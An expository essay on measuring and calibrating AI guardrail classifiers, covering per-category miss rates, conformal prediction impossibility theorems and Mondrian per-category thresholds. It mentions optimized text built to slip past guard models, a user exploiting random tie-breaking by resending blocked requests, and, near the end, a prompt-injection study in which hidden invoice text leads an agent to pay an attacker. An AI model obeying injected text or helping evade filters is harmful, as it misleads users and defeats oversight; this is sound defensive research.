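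Prompts from real users are scarcer. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, by Artificial Analysis, uses three test sets, including ToxicChat, a dataset of prompts that people typed into a public chatbot demonstration. Artificial Analysis describes its analysis as independent, but it worked with NVIDIA on the comparison, which includes NVIDIA's Nemotron guard models. The comparison covers newer models than *Poly-Guard* does, on 7,232 prompts. It reports overall scores without a breakdown by harm category, even though Artificial Analysis advises operators in high-stakes settings that catching the harms specific to their field matters more than the average.

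Roughly 7% of the ToxicChat prompts are toxic. This gives some idea of how common harmful requests were on one early chatbot, but not of how they divide into categories. The low rate also makes rare categories hard to study. The comparison used 5,083 ToxicChat prompts, so about 356 were toxic, and a category that made up 1% of those would have three or four prompts, too few to measure a miss rate.

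Logs of blocked requests distort each category's share of harmful requests because they leave out the ones the filter missed. Suppose harmful requests are split equally between fraud and self-harm, and the filter catches 90% of the fraud and 30% of the self-harm. Fraud will then make up 75% of the blocked requests and self-harm 25%. Self-harm looks rarer only because the filter misses more of it, so an analyst who compared these shares with miss rates would find higher miss rates in the "rare" categories even if all categories were equally common. Avoiding this requires people to label a random sample of all traffic, including what the filter let through. At ToxicChat's rate of harm, a category that makes up 1% of harmful requests would turn up about seven times in 10,000 prompts.

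Without such samples, one can only guess which categories are rare. Trafficking and child sexual exploitation are presumably much less common on Instagram than fake accounts and impersonation. Yet the three best models in the table missed 39% to 65% of prompts in identity misrepresentation and only 10% to 13% in trafficking and child sexual exploitation. This is weak evidence, since nobody has counted how often each category occurs, but the Instagram results fit a failure on common violations at least as well as a failure on rare ones.

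People who worry about rare categories usually have the gravest harms in mind, such as weapons of mass destruction. But among categories based on the EU AI Act, *Poly-Guard* found that attacks on guard models succeeded less often for practices that the act prohibits outright, such as subliminal manipulation, than for less strictly regulated ones, such as bias in insurance. The paper took harmful examples that five of the strongest guard models had all blocked and added text optimized to slip past a filter. On average, these attacks succeeded 20% of the time against WildGuard, which let through almost none involving prohibited practices, and 93% against the larger Granite Guardian.

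The developers suggest that severe violations have a clearer meaning, and that models get less training against attacks on the milder ones. Both explanations are plausible. The test is limited evidence about misses because it starts from prompts that every model had already blocked. A category where models miss most plain requests could still look robust on the few they catch. Also, a practice that the law prohibits isn't necessarily rare. The finding does count against the assumption that guard models are weakest where the harm is greatest.

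### Does rarity cause the misses?

*Poly-Guard* concludes from the spread across categories that some risks are "underrepresented or insufficiently addressed" when companies build guard models. It infers this from test results and doesn't count training examples. Outsiders couldn't count these for most products, since the training data is often proprietary, as *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) points out.

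The inference also concerns rarity in the training set, and a category that is rare among users' requests need not be rare there. Developers can write or generate as many examples as they like, and *Poly-Guard* generated tens of thousands. Conversely, a common harm will be scarce in training if the developer overlooks it. Lek and colleagues trained a guard model on 40,000 examples from two datasets. They balanced their sample between safe and unsafe content and between prompts and responses, but they don't describe any balancing by type of harm.

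The history of Llama Guard suggests that a classifier's performance in a category depends more on how well developers cover it than on how often users send such requests. Between the first version and the fourth, its F1 score for misinformation under Instagram's policies rose from 0.045 to 0.692 and its score for cybersecurity rose from 0.472 to 0.797, while its score for hate speech fell from 0.769 to 0.734. *Poly-Guard* describes the categories that improved as underrepresented or long-tail, again without counts. Meta probably widened the policy and the training data, since misinformation is unlikely to have gone from rare to common in that time, although the underlying language model changed too.

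Sometimes a "miss" means that the benchmark and the model follow different policies. According to Artificial Analysis, Google advertises ShieldGemma for four categories of harm. *Poly-Guard* tested it at default settings on 23 Instagram categories, including misuse of memorial accounts for dead users. A filter that allows such requests may be working as intended. An operator whose policy forbids them still has a gap to close, but the gap comes from the product's scope and would exist even if the requests were common.

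Wording may also explain the failures, and the evidence for it is better. Hartmann and colleagues found that the services often rely on words that name a group, such as "black", which helps explain why they block harmless speech about minorities and miss hatred that avoids such words. In a small example from Lek and colleagues, moving the phrase about credit card details to another place in a request could reverse a guard model's decision. In the medical benchmark, the hardest category for the general-purpose chat models was guidance on anaesthesia for illegal organ harvesting. Li and colleagues attribute this to the vocabulary it shares with legitimate teaching about anaesthesia. They didn't test that explanation, but the same problem arises in plant-identification models when a rare species resembles a common one. This can happen even if the harmful category isn't rare, provided that the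 harmless requests it resembles are common.

Disguise may also explain why the medical filter and the chat models behind it tended to fail on the same queries. When Li and colleagues put OpenAI's moderation service in front of Llama 3.1 8B, the service blocked 46% of the queries, but the rate of unsafe answers stayed at 1.6%. With Qwen 2.5 7B, the rate fell only from 20.7% to 18.5%. The filter was mostly blocking queries that these models would have refused anyway. With Mistral 7B, however, the rate fell from 38.9% to 22.9%, nearly as much as if the filter had blocked 46% of the queries at random. About 40% of the queries imitate a professional or forensic inquiry. Li and colleagues suspect that the service misses these in particular, but they don't report its results by level of disguise.

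If the scarcity of text about a group caused poor detection, one would expect different services to struggle with roughly the same groups. They don't. Hartmann and colleagues report a variant of AUC for eight groups. Ordinary AUC is the probability that a random hateful text scores higher than a random harmless one, so it doesn't depend on where anyone sets the threshold. (Their variant calculates this on a mixed sample for each group: half the texts are about that group, and the other half are a random draw from the whole dataset.) On ToxiGen, each of the five services had a different lowest group:

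| Service | Lowest group | AUC for that group | Highest group | AUC for that group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Black people | 68% | Women | 86% |
| Google | Disabled people | 41% | Women | 76% |
| Microsoft | LGBTQIA+ people | 49% | Women | 71% |
| OpenAI | Women | 82% | Disabled people | 93% |
| Perspective | Latinx people | 72% | Women | 90% |

OpenAI's classifier does best on the group where Google's does worst. How often people write about each group in general cannot explain this table, though scarcity within each company's own data could still play a part, since training sets differ between companies. Four of the five services do best on hatred of women, which would fit the idea that plentiful data improves performance, but OpenAI's does worst on it.

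Another cause of failures in the audit, and the easiest to fix, is a threshold that is too high for implicit hate. This accounts for much of Perspective's miss rate on ToxiGen. Its AUC on the whole dataset was 82.9%, so it ranked most hateful texts above most harmless ones, yet it missed 75.4% of the hateful texts and blocked only 1.2% of the harmless ones. Where a model ranks a category's requests fairly well but scores them low, a separate threshold can reduce misses without retraining. It can help much less where the ranking is poor, as with Microsoft's service on hatred of LGBTQIA+ people, where the AUC of 49% is no better than chance.

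Measuring how much rarity contributes to these failures would require varying it. With a guard model whose training data is known, a researcher could remove most of one category's training examples, retrain the model and measure how far the scores of that category's test prompts fall, then repeat this for categories that do and don't resemble harmless requests. Until then, operators can't assume that a classifier does well on common categories or badly on rare ones, and have to measure both.

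## What do the impossibility theorems rule out, and what do they leave open?

An operator can measure a category separately only if someone has thought to name it. A guarantee that held for every prompt would need no categories, because if a filter caught each harmful prompt with probability at least 95%, its average catch rate would be at least 95% for any group of harmful prompts, however rare or unexpected. Statisticians have proved that no useful method can provide this guarantee without assumptions about the data. They have also proved that a compromise, protecting every group above a certain size, achieves little more than a stricter overall target. Neither result rules out guarantees for a fixed list of harm categories.

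### Guarantees for every single request

Vovk calls this guarantee object conditional validity. A method that takes n labelled examples and outputs a prediction set for each new prompt satisfies it if, for every data distribution and almost every prompt x, the set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − α, given that the new prompt is x. ("Almost every" means the exceptions have a total probability of zero.) Because x is fixed, the only randomness is in the n examples and in the label, if the same text can be harmful from one user and harmless from another.

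Split conformal prediction doesn't meet this standard. With many calibration prompts, the threshold barely changes from one calibration set to the next, so the filter nearly always misses a harmful prompt that scores well below the threshold.

Adapting a lemma by the statisticians Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, Vovk proved that any method that does meet the standard is useless. If a method has the per-request guarantee at level 1 − α, then for every data distribution, every label y and almost every prompt x that has no probability mass of its own,

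P(the prediction set for x contains y) ≥ 1 − α,

where the probability is over the labelled examples. A prompt has no mass of its own if the chance of receiving exactly that prompt is zero, as with an exact number drawn from a continuous range.

This bound applies to both the right and the wrong label. With a 5% target, the set for a bread recipe request contains "harmless" and "harmful" with probability at least 95% each, so it contains both at least 90% of the time. The method would mark almost every request "could be either", and the average set would have at least 1.9 of the two labels. A method that ignores the data does just as well by outputting both labels 95% of the time, at random, and no label otherwise. It satisfies the guarantee because its set contains the true label with probability 95%, whichever label that is.

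The same limit applies to a filter that can only block or allow. Suppose the filter blocks each harmful request with probability at least 95%, whatever the distribution. We can turn its decisions into prediction sets by assigning {harmless, harmful} to each request it blocks and {harmless} to each request it allows. These sets satisfy the per-request guarantee, so by the theorem they contain "harmful" at least 95% of the time for almost every request. The filter therefore blocks at least 95% of harmless requests.

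The proof uses two distributions that we can't distinguish by looking at a sample. A short version by Angelopoulos and colleagues starts with any distribution P in which every exact prompt has probability zero, and any prompt x, such as a request for a bread recipe.

1. Define a second distribution, P′, which produces x with the label "harmful" with a small probability ε and otherwise draws from P.
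2. Under P′, the prompt x has positive probability and is always harmful, since P itself never produces it. The guarantee covers every distribution, including P′. So when the examples come from P′, the set for x contains "harmful" with probability at least 1 − α.
3. A sample of n examples from P′ includes the added prompt with probability at most nε. Otherwise it is just a sample from P. So when the examples come from P, the set for x contains "harmful" with probability at least 1 − α − nε.
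4. Since ε can be as small as one likes, that probability is at least 1 − α.

With 1,000 examples and an ε of one in a million, for instance, nε is 0.1%, and the set contains "harmful" at least 94.9% of the time. The same steps work for "harmless", because a sample that doesn't include x can't show which label x has, and the guarantee has to hold whichever label is correct.

This argument holds however the method works, so a better classifier doesn't help. Easy data doesn't help either, because a method with this guarantee gives vague answers on every distribution, even the well-behaved ones where, as Angelopoulos and colleagues point out, one might have hoped for precise answers.

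Unlabelled traffic, which operators have plenty of, doesn't help either. Vovk's proof keeps the distribution of prompts fixed and changes only the labels, in a region so small that the sample will probably miss it. So even an operator who knew exactly how often each prompt occurs would face the same bound.

### The same result from hypothesis testing

In *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*, Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026) derive the impossibility from a theorem about statistical tests that Kraft published in 1955 and credited to Le Cam. They treat a prediction set as the result of testing each label and leaving out those the test rejects. Rejecting the true label is a false alarm, and the coverage guarantee limits its probability to α. To keep sets small, the test also has to reject wrong labels often.

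Fix a prompt x₀ with no mass of its own, and suppose that its label is picked uniformly at random from all the possible labels. The probability that the test rejects this random label is its power. According to Kraft's theorem, if a test's false-alarm probability is at most α for every distribution in some class, its power against an alternative is at most α plus the distance between that alternative and the class. (The distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, and the class here includes mixtures of its members.)

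The guarantee covers every distribution, including one identical to P except that the label at x₀ is random. Changing the label at a single prompt of probability zero doesn't affect the n examples, so the distance between this distribution and the alternative is zero. The power is therefore at most α, and a random label stays in the set with probability at least 1 − α. With two labels and a 5% target, the average set size is at least 2 × 0.95 = 1.9, as in Vovk's theorem.

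This proof needs no ε because Tibshirani and colleagues require the guarantee to hold at every prompt in the distribution's support. Vovk allows exceptions with a total probability of zero, and a single prompt could be one of them, so Vovk has to relabel a small region. Both proofs reach the same conclusion, but the newer one makes it clearer that a better method won't help, because a useful per-request guarantee would need a test that can distinguish a distribution from itself.

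### Do the theorems apply to text?

Taken literally, Vovk's theorem doesn't restrict a text filter. The theorem covers only prompts with probability zero. Prompts are finite strings of characters, so the set of possible prompts is countable, and any distribution over it gives positive probability to every prompt that can occur.

Vovk notes that where a prompt has positive probability, a method can in principle meet the guarantee by using only earlier copies of that prompt, and that its answers can be precise if there are enough copies. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe the procedure for features that take finitely many values. Each value gets its own cut-off, calibrated on the examples that share it. If a value never appears in the calibration set, its prediction set includes every label. With a 5% target error rate, the prediction set for a prompt can leave out a label only if the calibration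 set has at least 19 labelled copies of that exact prompt.

Some prompts probably recur that often, such as jailbreak templates that users copy from a forum, but an operator could look up the earlier labels for those. A classifier is mainly useful for prompts that nobody has labelled, and for them the proof needs only a small change. Suppose x makes up a fraction p of all requests, and let P′ be the same as P except that x is always harmful. A sample of n examples includes x with probability at most np, and a sample without x is equally likely under both distributions. The set for x must therefore contain "harmful" with probability at least 1 − α − np. With 10,000 labelled examples and a prompt that makes up one in a billion requests, np is 0.001%, so the bound falls from 95% to 94.999%.

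*Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios* (2024) extends Vovk's theorem in a similar way, for numerical labels and for features whose values each have probability much smaller than 1/n.

A related result in *Distribution-free inference for regression* (Lee and Barber, 2021) gives an idea of how rare repetition has to be. The paper studies confidence intervals for the average label at a given feature value. If harmful counts as 1 and harmless as 0, this average is the probability that a given prompt is harmful. The width of the intervals depends on the sample size n and the effective support size M, the number of distinct values needed to account for most of the probability. If M is much larger than n², the sample will probably contain no value twice, and the intervals stay wide, as they do for continuous data. If M is much smaller than n², narrow intervals are possible, with a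 width that shrinks in proportion to M^(1/4)/n^(1/2). This is true even when M is larger than n and most values never appear in the sample.

For 10,000 labelled prompts, n² is 100 million. A chat service with many millions of users very likely receives more distinct prompts than that, though a specialized internal tool might not. This comparison is rough because Lee and Barber's intervals are for a probability and their coverage is an average over prompts. Their lower bound on the width also depends on how much labels vary for the same prompt, so it is zero if a prompt's text always determines its label. The 1 − α − np bound has no such limitation, and it is the better reason to think that a per-request guarantee is unattainable for new prompts.

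### Every group above a minimum size

A guarantee could perhaps leave out only very small groups. Barber and colleagues studied this compromise, which requires an error rate of at most α in every group that makes up at least a minimum share, p_min, of the population, whatever the distribution and without anyone having to name the groups. With a 5% target and a p_min of 10%, the bound would apply to any set of prompts that makes up at least a tenth of the population, whether it is fraud in coded language or all prompts with an even number of letters.

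One way to achieve this is to tighten the overall target to α × p_min, as for a single rare category. This protects all groups of that size at once. Protecting every group of 1% therefore requires an overall target of 0.05% and at least 1,999 harmful calibration prompts, the same as protecting the weapons category alone. Barber and colleagues call this solution trivial because it makes every prediction more cautious without adapting to the hard cases. Their main theorem shows that no distribution-free method does substantially better.

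For a filter with a fixed threshold, simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose the filter misses 0.2% of harmful requests. Those requests and any other 0.8% together form a group with a 1% share, and the filter misses 20% of this group. To hold the group's miss rate to 5%, the filter can miss at most 0.05% of harmful requests overall, which is exactly the tightened target. The guarantee covers every large enough group, including one made up of the filter's own mistakes. (A calibrated threshold varies from one calibration set to another, but with a large set it varies so little that the argument is nearly exact.)

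The theorem itself is about numerical labels, such as a patient's change in blood pressure, where the prediction sets are intervals and the cost of caution is their length. It says that if no feature value has any mass of its own, the average length of the intervals is at least the smallest value, over all c between 0 and 1, of

(1 − α)/(1 − cα) × L(1 − cα·p_min).

Here L(1 − t) is the shortest average length that intervals with overall coverage 1 − t could have, even if their designer knew the distribution. Setting c to 1 gives the length that results from tightening the target to α × p_min. With smaller values of c, the method tightens the target further but outputs an empty set at random a small fraction of the time.

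Suppose each label is a predictable value plus noise from a standard normal distribution. Someone who knew the predictable value could add and subtract 1.96 to get 95% coverage at every feature value. A method that guarantees 95% coverage for every 1% group, under all distributions, needs intervals as long as those with 99.95% overall coverage. These extend 3.48 in each direction, which makes them 78% longer. They have to be this long even on such easy data because the guarantee also has to hold on difficult data.

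The proof is difficult because groups are defined by feature values, so the unusual labels can't be selected directly. Barber and colleagues get around this by drawing a list of N examples from P, with N far larger than n², and treating the list as the whole population. Every feature value on the list is different, so any set of examples, including those with unusual labels, can be defined as a group by its feature values. The guarantee must hold for this population too, and a sample from the list looks just like a sample from P unless it includes the same entry twice, which has a probability of at most n(n + 1)/(2N). The method must therefore cover even unusual labels with probability 1 − α, as long as their total share is at least p_min, which makes the intervals long. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove this step for labels of any kind, so it also holds for "harmful" and "harmless".

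Another compromise is to require the per-request guarantee for most prompts instead of all of them. Suppose the probability of a miss has to be at most 5% for 99% of harmful prompts. A filter with a fixed threshold either catches a given prompt or misses it, so it meets this requirement if it misses at most 1% of harmful requests overall. This is again an average guarantee, with a stricter target. Angelopoulos and colleagues leave the general result, that the two compromises are essentially equivalent and so equally hard to achieve, as an exercise for the reader.

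### What remains possible

The theorems rule out only guarantees that hold for every distribution, so one way to get a guarantee is to make assumptions about the distribution. Tibshirani and colleagues give the example of linear regression with normally distributed noise, where the standard prediction interval has exactly the intended coverage at every feature value. Lei and Wasserman made weaker assumptions, mainly that similar inputs have similar label distributions, and constructed prediction sets whose coverage at each point approaches the target as the amount of data grows.

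That assumption is doubtful for harmful requests because two prompts can be almost identical and have opposite labels, as the harmless examples in *Poly-Guard* show. An operator could try to represent prompts so that such pairs are far apart, but would then have to assume that this works for unlabelled prompts.

The other way is to limit the groups. Both impossibility proofs depend on groups that the sample can't reveal, such as a single prompt it doesn't contain. When the operator fixes the harm categories in advance, the sample can cover each one. For example, if fraud makes up 20% of harmful requests, a random sample of 1,000 harmful prompts will contain about 200 fraud prompts, which show how the classifier scores fraud. This is why calibrating within each category works for any fixed, finite list of categories.

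Vovk compared a pooled cut-off with separate cut-offs for spam and legitimate email on a collection of 4,601 emails, using 999 for calibration and a 5% target error rate. Over eight random splits, the pooled cut-off gave average error rates of 9.1% for spam and 3.6% for legitimate email. With separate cut-offs, both averages were just over 5%.

Some families of groups are too large to list but still far smaller than the family of all groups. One example is the family of all balls, each consisting of the prompts within some distance of a given point. Barber and colleagues show that whether a guarantee is feasible for such a family depends on its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. A family shatters a set of points if, for every subset of those points, some group in the family contains that subset and none of the other points. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the family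 shatters. If each prompt is a point in d-dimensional space, the family of all balls has a VC dimension of d + 1, and so does the family of all half-spaces (everything on one side of a flat boundary).

If the family's VC dimension is at least 2n + 2, no method does essentially better than tightening the overall target. This result requires that the family shatter almost every set of that size and that the guarantee hold for all exchangeable data. For a guarantee that covers only independent draws, Barber and colleagues prove impossibility only when the VC dimension is far larger than n².

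A modified version of split conformal prediction works well if the family of groups has a VC dimension far below p_min × n/log²(n). For each new point, it finds every group in the family that contains the point and has enough calibration examples, calculates a cut-off for each, and uses the most cautious one. The guarantee holds for any family, and a low VC dimension keeps the intervals from being much longer than necessary. But searching all the groups may take too much computation, and Barber and colleagues leave open how to do it efficiently.

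The two conditions leave a wide range of sample sizes that neither theorem covers. Suppose prompts are points in 768 dimensions and the family consists of all half-spaces, so its VC dimension is 769. The impossibility result then applies only to samples of up to 383 examples. With a p_min of 1%, the positive result needs far more than 22 million examples, ignoring a constant whose value the theorem doesn't specify.

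Named harm categories, such as the twelve AILuminate hazards, are well within the feasible range, so the impossibility theorems don't rule out certifying a filter for each of these hazards. A family needs at least 2^m different groups to shatter m points, so a family of K groups has a VC dimension of at most log₂ K. The twelve hazards and the group of all harmful requests make thirteen groups, so their VC dimension is at most 3. This bound holds even if the hazards overlap, although overlapping categories need different calibration methods.

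The impossibility theorems limit how finely an operator can divide requests into categories. A guarantee for fraud is still an average over fraud requests, so it can hold even if the classifier misses a rare kind of fraud. The operator could make that kind its own category and calibrate for it separately, then divide the new category in the same way. But a 5% target requires at least 19 harmful calibration prompts per category, so 999 prompts are enough for at most 52 separate categories. If the operator kept dividing until each category contained a single prompt, the guarantee would apply to each request, but nearly all the categories would have no calibration examples.

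## How is a separate guarantee for each category made, and what does it cost?

To guarantee a miss rate for each category, an operator sorts the harmful calibration prompts by category and sets a separate threshold on each group. New requests don't come labeled as fraud or self-harm, so the operator doesn't know which threshold to apply. Checking each request against every category's threshold keeps the guarantees, but the filter then blocks more harmless requests, sometimes many more.

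### Calibrating within each category

Statisticians call this method Mondrian conformal prediction, after the painter Piet Mondrian, whose best-known canvases consist of separate rectangles. The operator starts with a taxonomy, a rule that assigns every example to a category. Vovk lets this rule depend on the data used to train the classifier, but not on the calibration set. For a category k with n_k calibration prompts and a target of α_k, the operator sorts the scores of those prompts from lowest to highest and calculates

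r_k = ⌊α_k(n_k + 1)⌋.

The threshold t_k is the r_k-th lowest score.

The proof applies the same rank argument within a category. Suppose the calibration prompts and the new request are exchangeable, the new request belongs to category k, and we know every prompt's category but none of the scores. Reordering the whole collection would not change the joint distribution, so reordering only the prompts in category k doesn't either. Without ties, the new request's score is equally likely to hold any of the n_k + 1 ranks in its category. It falls below t_k only if it is among the r_k lowest, which has probability r_k/(n_k + 1), at most α_k. Ties can't raise the probability above α_k, for the same reason as with a pooled threshold. The result holds for every n_k, so it doesn't matter whether a random sample of 1,000 harmful prompts contains 690 fraud prompts or 710.

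Each category's guarantee depends only on calibration prompts from that category, so the calibration set doesn't have to reflect how common each category is. An operator can collect 999 fraud prompts and 999 weapons prompts even if fraud is 70 times as common, as long as each group resembles the real requests in its category.

In Vovk's spam experiment, using separate cut-offs for spam and legitimate email made their average error rates nearly equal. The share of messages that got two labels or none, and so would need to be decided some other way, rose only from 1.4% to 1.5%. But this was an easy case, because spam made up roughly two-fifths of the messages and the underlying classifier, an ensemble of decision trees, already had an error rate close to the 5% target.

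The error rate with separate cut-offs also varied across the eight random splits, from 2.9% to 7.9% for spam and from 3.7% to 6.9% for legitimate email. Some of this variation is noise from the test sets, which had only about 390 spam messages each. The rest reflects real differences in the error rate, because any one calibration set can produce a cut-off that is too high.

Vovk also divided the messages by how many dollar signs they contained. With the pooled cut-off, the error rate was 6.7% for messages with few dollar signs and 2.9% for the others. Calibrating these two groups separately would be simple to apply, since software can count the dollar signs in a new message and pick the right cut-off. Whether a new message is spam is unknown, so the method tries both labels. It compares the message with the calibration spam to decide whether "spam" stays in the prediction set, and with the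 legitimate email to decide whether "email" does. A harmful-request filter can try each harm category in the same way.

### When the category is unknown

Yang and Jin (2026), in *Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction*, point out that earlier methods for group guarantees need to know which group a new case belongs to. In one of their examples, a model trained on data from several hospitals is used on a patient whose hospital is unknown. They calculate a prediction set for each hospital and output the union. The union contains the true label whenever the correct hospital's set does, so its coverage is at least as high as that set's.

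For a filter, this means giving each category its own test. The classifier produces a score s_k(x) for each category k, the operator calibrates a threshold t_k for that score on harmful prompts from the category, and the filter blocks a request if any score reaches its threshold. A miss requires the request to fall below every threshold, including the one for its own category. So for a request in category k,

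P(miss) ≤ P(s_k(x) < t_k) ≤ α_k.

This bound holds even if the other tests are inaccurate or strongly correlated, because they can only block more requests. It also holds for requests with several labels, as long as the calibration prompts for each category include ones with second labels too. A request that is both fraud and a privacy violation counts towards both miss rates. Yang and Jin prove that the guarantee also holds for any mixture of the groups. If the miss rate is at most 5% in each category, it is at most 5% overall, whatever each category's share.

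Some guard models can produce a score for each category. *Shieldstral* (2026) describes a three-billion-parameter model that takes a plain-language question about a safety concern and the content to check. The model computes its score from the probabilities it gives to "yes" and "no". An operator could ask it about each of the twelve AILuminate hazards, though that might take twelve runs of the model for every request.

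*Conformal LLM Multi-label Text Classification with Binary Relevance Approach* (Örnbratt and Hallberg Szabadváry, 2025) is the nearest example in text moderation. They fine-tuned BERT, an older and much smaller language model, on Wikipedia comments with six overlapping toxicity labels, such as insult, threat and identity hate, and calibrated each label separately. A fuller account, *Applying Conformal Prediction for LLM Multi-Label Text Classification* (Örnbratt, 2025), reports that coverage, the fraction of all comments whose true labels were all in the prediction set, closely followed its target. About nine-tenths of the comments were non-toxic, so this result can't show whether the thresholds for rare labels worked. In one version of the experiment, only 62 calibration comments were threats, too few to support an error rate below about 15.5% by the formula Örnbratt used.

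A filter with a single harm score can use the same approach with less computation, because the model runs only once per request. The operator calculates a threshold for each category on that score, and the filter blocks every request that reaches the lowest threshold. This is the same as running a separate test for each category with identical scores, so the proof above still applies. The method works with any existing guard model, but it applies the threshold needed for the worst-scored category to every request.

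Another option is routing, in which a model predicts each request's category and the filter applies only that category's threshold. This usually blocks fewer harmless requests because each one faces a single test. If the operator also sorts the calibration prompts by predicted category, the guarantee holds within each predicted category, which software can determine for a new request, but it doesn't carry over to the true categories.

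Suppose weapons requests are 1% of harmful requests and fraud is 70%, and the router sends 40% of the weapons requests to the fraud test. These weapons requests make up less than 0.6% of the harmful requests in that test, so the filter could miss all of them and still have a miss rate below 5% for predicted fraud. If it also misses 5% of the weapons requests that the router classifies correctly, its miss rate for weapons is 43%. Calibrating each threshold on the true categories instead only guarantees that the miss rate for weapons is at most 5% plus the fraction sent to the wrong test, or 45%.

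### The cost in harmless requests

Suppose the pooled threshold in the running example is 0.6, and 1% of harmless requests score at least that high. At this threshold, as before, the filter misses 80% of weapons requests but at most 5% of each other category. The table shows, with figures that are also invented, the threshold each category would need on the shared score for a 5% miss rate, and the fraction of harmless requests that would reach that threshold. The last column assumes the classifier has a separate score for each category, and that the weapons score is better than the shared one at distinguishing weapons requests from harmless ones.

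| Category | Threshold on the shared score | Harmless requests that reach it | Harmless requests blocked by the category's own test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 0.70 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Hate | 0.62 | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| Self-harm | 0.60 | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| Weapons | 0.20 | 12% | 3% |

With the shared score, the filter has to apply the weapons threshold of 0.20 to every request, which raises the false-block rate from 1% to 12%. A million requests, 1% of them harmful, would include 100 weapons requests. The filter would catch 95 of these instead of 20, but it would block 118,800 harmless requests instead of 9,900, or about 1,450 extra false blocks for each extra weapons request caught. The lower threshold would also catch more fraud, hate and self-harm requests, but even if it caught all of them, there would be about 320 extra false blocks for each extra harmful request caught.

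With separate scores, the false-block rate is at least that of the worst test, 3%, and at most the sum of all four, 5%. It would be near 3% if the same harmless requests set off several tests, and near 5% if each test blocked different ones. The improvement over the shared score comes entirely from the better weapons score. If the weapons test still blocked 12% of harmless requests, the whole filter would block between 12% and 14%, so the extra tests would bring no benefit. The false-block rate also tends to rise with the number of tests. For example, twelve tests that each block 1% of harmless requests could together block 12%.

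These false blocks would affect some users more than others. If weapons requests score low because they look like chemistry homework, a threshold low enough to catch them will also block a lot of chemistry homework. The false-block rate could be 12% on average but far higher for chemistry students.

The worst case is a category with so few examples that r_k is zero. That category's test has to block every request, so the whole filter blocks everything, however much data the other categories have. *Class-Conditional Conformal Triage for ICAO Face-Image Compliance under Class Imbalance* (2026), which checks face photographs against an international standard, applies the same rule by including a class's label in every prediction set when that class has too few calibration examples.

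An operator can flag fewer harmless requests by training the scores to account for these guarantees. Yang and Jin prove that the smallest prediction sets that satisfy every group's guarantee at a given input come from one shared score. This score is a weighted sum of the label probabilities in each group, with positive weights only for groups whose guarantee is only just met. In their experiments, which included satellite images and medical data, learning such a score made the sets much smaller than a union of ordinary ones, and often about as small as a set for a single group. For a filter, the equivalent would be giving weapons prompts more weight in training, so that their threshold doesn't have to be so far below the others. This can only help if the model can learn to distinguish weapons requests from the harmless requests they resemble.

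A weaker guarantee would also need less calibration data. Combes, Coeurjolly and Dervillé (2026), in *Macro Mondrian Conformal Risk Control*, object that separate calibration divides the data among the groups and gives uninformative results for scarce ones. They bound a weighted average of the groups' error rates instead. If the four categories in the running example have equal weights, the average miss rate is 22.75%, so the filter would fail a 5% target even though its overall miss rate is 3.45%. But a filter could meet this target and still miss 20% of weapons requests, if it missed nothing in the other three categories. With twelve equally weighted categories, it could miss up to 60% of the requests in one of them.

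### Guaranteeing few false blocks as well

Calibrating on harmless examples alone can give the false-block rate its own guarantee. Bista and colleagues tested this approach in a phishing filter. With a fine-tuned BERT model, and with phishing making up 2% of emails, conformal calibration reduced false alarms from 83 to 58 per 10,000 emails and left detection almost unchanged.

A single threshold can't always guarantee both the miss rate and the false-block rate. In the running example, a 5% miss rate for weapons requires a threshold of 0.20 on the shared score, while a 1% false-block rate requires 0.60. The operator can keep both guarantees by blocking requests that score 0.60 or above, allowing those below 0.20, and sending the rest to a reviewer. A harmful request then counts as a miss only if the filter allows it without review. The face-photo triage bounds the probability of automatically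 clearing a photo that violates the standard in the same way. In the running example, however, 11% of harmless requests would go to review, or about 109,000 in every million requests, and a chat service probably couldn't review that many.

The guarantee on false blocks is also an average, taken over all harmless traffic. Bista and colleagues state that their guarantee doesn't extend to subgroups. A filter could meet a 1% limit overall while blocking most harmless requests from a small group of users, for the same reason that a pooled miss rate can hide a rare harm.

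### Stricter targets for worse harms

The categories don't all need the same target. Vovk notes that an operator may want different error levels for different kinds of example, since losing a legitimate email usually does much more damage than letting one spam message through. In the running example, the operator might choose targets of 5% for fraud and hate, 2% for self-harm and 1% for weapons. The overall miss rate would then be at most 4.69%, the average of the targets weighted by each category's share.

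Relaxing the target for one category reduces the number of harmless requests blocked only in some designs. If each category has its own test, relaxing the fraud target from 5% to 10% raises the fraud threshold, so that test blocks fewer harmless requests. The same change has no effect when all categories share one score and the lowest threshold is used, because the weapons threshold is the lowest and applies to every request.

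How much a stricter target for one kind of error increases the other kind depends on how the scores are distributed. When Bista and colleagues tightened the false-alarm target from 1% to 0.1%, BERT's detection rate fell only from 99.5% to 96.8%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 87.5% to 4.0%. Claude's scores took only eleven distinct values, and the stricter target ruled out almost all of them. With scores that coarse, a small change in the target of a test for weapons requests could take it from blocking few harmless requests to blocking most of them.

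Breaking ties at random is one remedy for coarse scores, because the filter then blocks only some of the requests that share a score. In Bista and colleagues' experiments with GPT-4o and a 1% target, this raised the detection rate from 56.4% to 80.0%, but 17.2% of the decisions then depended on the random draw. A user could exploit this in a harmful-request filter by resending a blocked request until it got through.

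The operator has to choose the targets before looking at the thresholds they produce, because trying several targets and keeping the most convenient threshold makes it more likely that the threshold is too high by chance.

### A test on the tool calls of AI agents

The closest security test of separate guarantees is the study of AI agents by Rahman and colleagues. An agent acts through tool calls, which are structured commands, such as "send email", with named arguments, or fields. In a prompt injection attack, hidden text in a web page or email is meant to change what the agent does. In the study's example, an agent reads an invoice and sends the payment to an attacker's account. Text from an untrusted source may reasonably affect the amount of a payment or the wording of an email, but it shouldn't determine which account is paid or who receives the email.

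The study gives every field one of six roles: target (where an action goes), credential, command, selector, control or content. A field counts as violated if untrusted text changed its value against the user's intent. Its score is its similarity to the untrusted text minus its similarity to the user's prompt, and the system allows the field if the score is at most a threshold τ. For each role r, the threshold is the largest τ for which

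(v_r(τ) + 1) / (n_r + 1) ≤ α(r).

Here n_r is the number of calibration fields with that role, and v_r(τ) is the number of those fields that are violated but would be allowed. The added 1 counts the new field as a possible violation. If every calibration field is violated, this rule is the same as taking the r_k-th lowest score.

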